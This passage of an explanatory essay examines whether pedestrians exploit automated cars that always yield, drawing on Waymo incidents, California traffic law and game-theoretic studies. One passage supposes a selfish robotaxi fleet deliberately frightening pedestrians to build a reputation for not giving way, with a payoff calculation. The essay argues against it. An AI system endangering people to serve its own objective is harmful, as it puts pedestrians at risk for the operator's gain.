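Serious incidents do not always involve a contest over who goes first. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said in a statement, reposted in AutoSpies' *Waymo Reveals One Of Its Self Driving Vehicles Has Struck A Child*, that the child suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, told Waymo that it intended to investigate. By Waymo's account, there was no time for the car and the child to interact over who would go first, and the car's speed beforehand mattered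 more than any model of the child's reward.

A disputed near miss in San Francisco shows why stopping may not be enough. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a two-year-old fell in a crosswalk. Her father says a Waymo car nearly ran her over, stopping within 13 feet (4 metres) of her, while Waymo says the car would not have hit her. Even if Waymo is right, the family had the kind of fright that a personal-space deterrent would inflict, though they had done nothing to exploit the car.

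### What the law and a reputation change

In many of these encounters, the law determines who goes first. Section 21950 of the California Vehicle Code requires drivers to yield to a pedestrian crossing in a marked crosswalk, or in an unmarked one at an intersection, so a pedestrian who crosses there is not exploiting a car that stops for her. The same section forbids pedestrians to step suddenly into the path of a vehicle that is dangerously close, or to delay traffic unnecessarily while in a crosswalk. "Exploitation" better describes these cases, as well as stepping out between crossings to force a car to stop.

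Traffic law has been harder to enforce when there is no driver to fine. *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (Treiß, 2025) describes how police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a fine. A state law due to take effect in July 2026 would make the operating company liable in such cases. That gives companies a reason to obey traffic law even when driving more assertively would save time.

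A pedestrian still takes a risk when she steps out in front of a car that always tries to stop. If she steps out within the car's stopping distance, it cannot stop in time. She may also have to cross a second lane. If her collision loss is 10,000 points and there is a 1% chance that a human driver in that lane fails to stop, she should wait even if the robotaxi is certain to yield. Her advantage is therefore greatest on slow streets where most cars are automated, which is where Millard-Ball's scenario is set.

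Repeated meetings can make exploitation easier. Cars in a fleet share software, so a pedestrian who learns how one behaves has learned about all of them, whereas the next human driver may behave quite differently. The experiments by Karpus and colleagues do not test this effect because each participant played only once.

A fleet could use the same fact to build a reputation for not giving way. Suppose it loses 10,000 points in a collision and gains 50 whenever a pedestrian lets one of its cars pass instead of making it wait. If a single collision made pedestrians more cautious, the fleet would recover the loss after about 200 such meetings. A selfish fleet has a stronger incentive to frighten people than a single car does, and the incentive grows with the number of cars. The fleet could easily lose more than 10,000 points through public anger or a revoked permit, but a fixed limit on the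 risk to pedestrians would rule out the strategy even without those penalties.

The cars could build a safer reputation by always yielding where the law requires it and always braking for anyone who steps out, but continuing when they have priority and the pedestrian is still on the kerb. Pedestrians could learn this rule without anyone being hit. Some would still step out to force a stop, and the company would have to accept that delay. Changing the rule through a software update would also create a danger, because pedestrians might still rely on the old behaviour.

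### How much exploitation the evidence supports

The minibus trials show that some people will exploit a vehicle that always stops, but at the reported frequency this was a nuisance, not gridlock. The robotaxi reports do not establish large-scale exploitation. Some describe cars that failed to yield, and Waymo complained about disrupted traffic but did not identify pedestrians as the cause. But these findings are weak evidence against Millard-Ball's prediction, because it assumes that cars always yield and that most traffic is automated.

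*Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction Modeling Platform* used inverse reinforcement learning to study recorded encounters between automated vehicles and pedestrians in Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The encounters were most competitive in Las Vegas and least competitive in Singapore, which suggests that local conditions matter. But pedestrians in Las Vegas may compete just as hard with human drivers, so the difference between cities does not show that people are taking advantage of automation.

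Injury counts and individual complaints cannot settle the question either. Researchers would need to know how often pedestrians step out in front of automated cars that have the right of way, how long those cars then wait, and how often pedestrians do the same to human drivers at those crossings. Waymo's move to a more assertive driving style offers a natural test. If pedestrians had been exploiting the old style, they should have stepped out less often as they learned about the new one. The cars' recordings from before and after the change could show whether they did.
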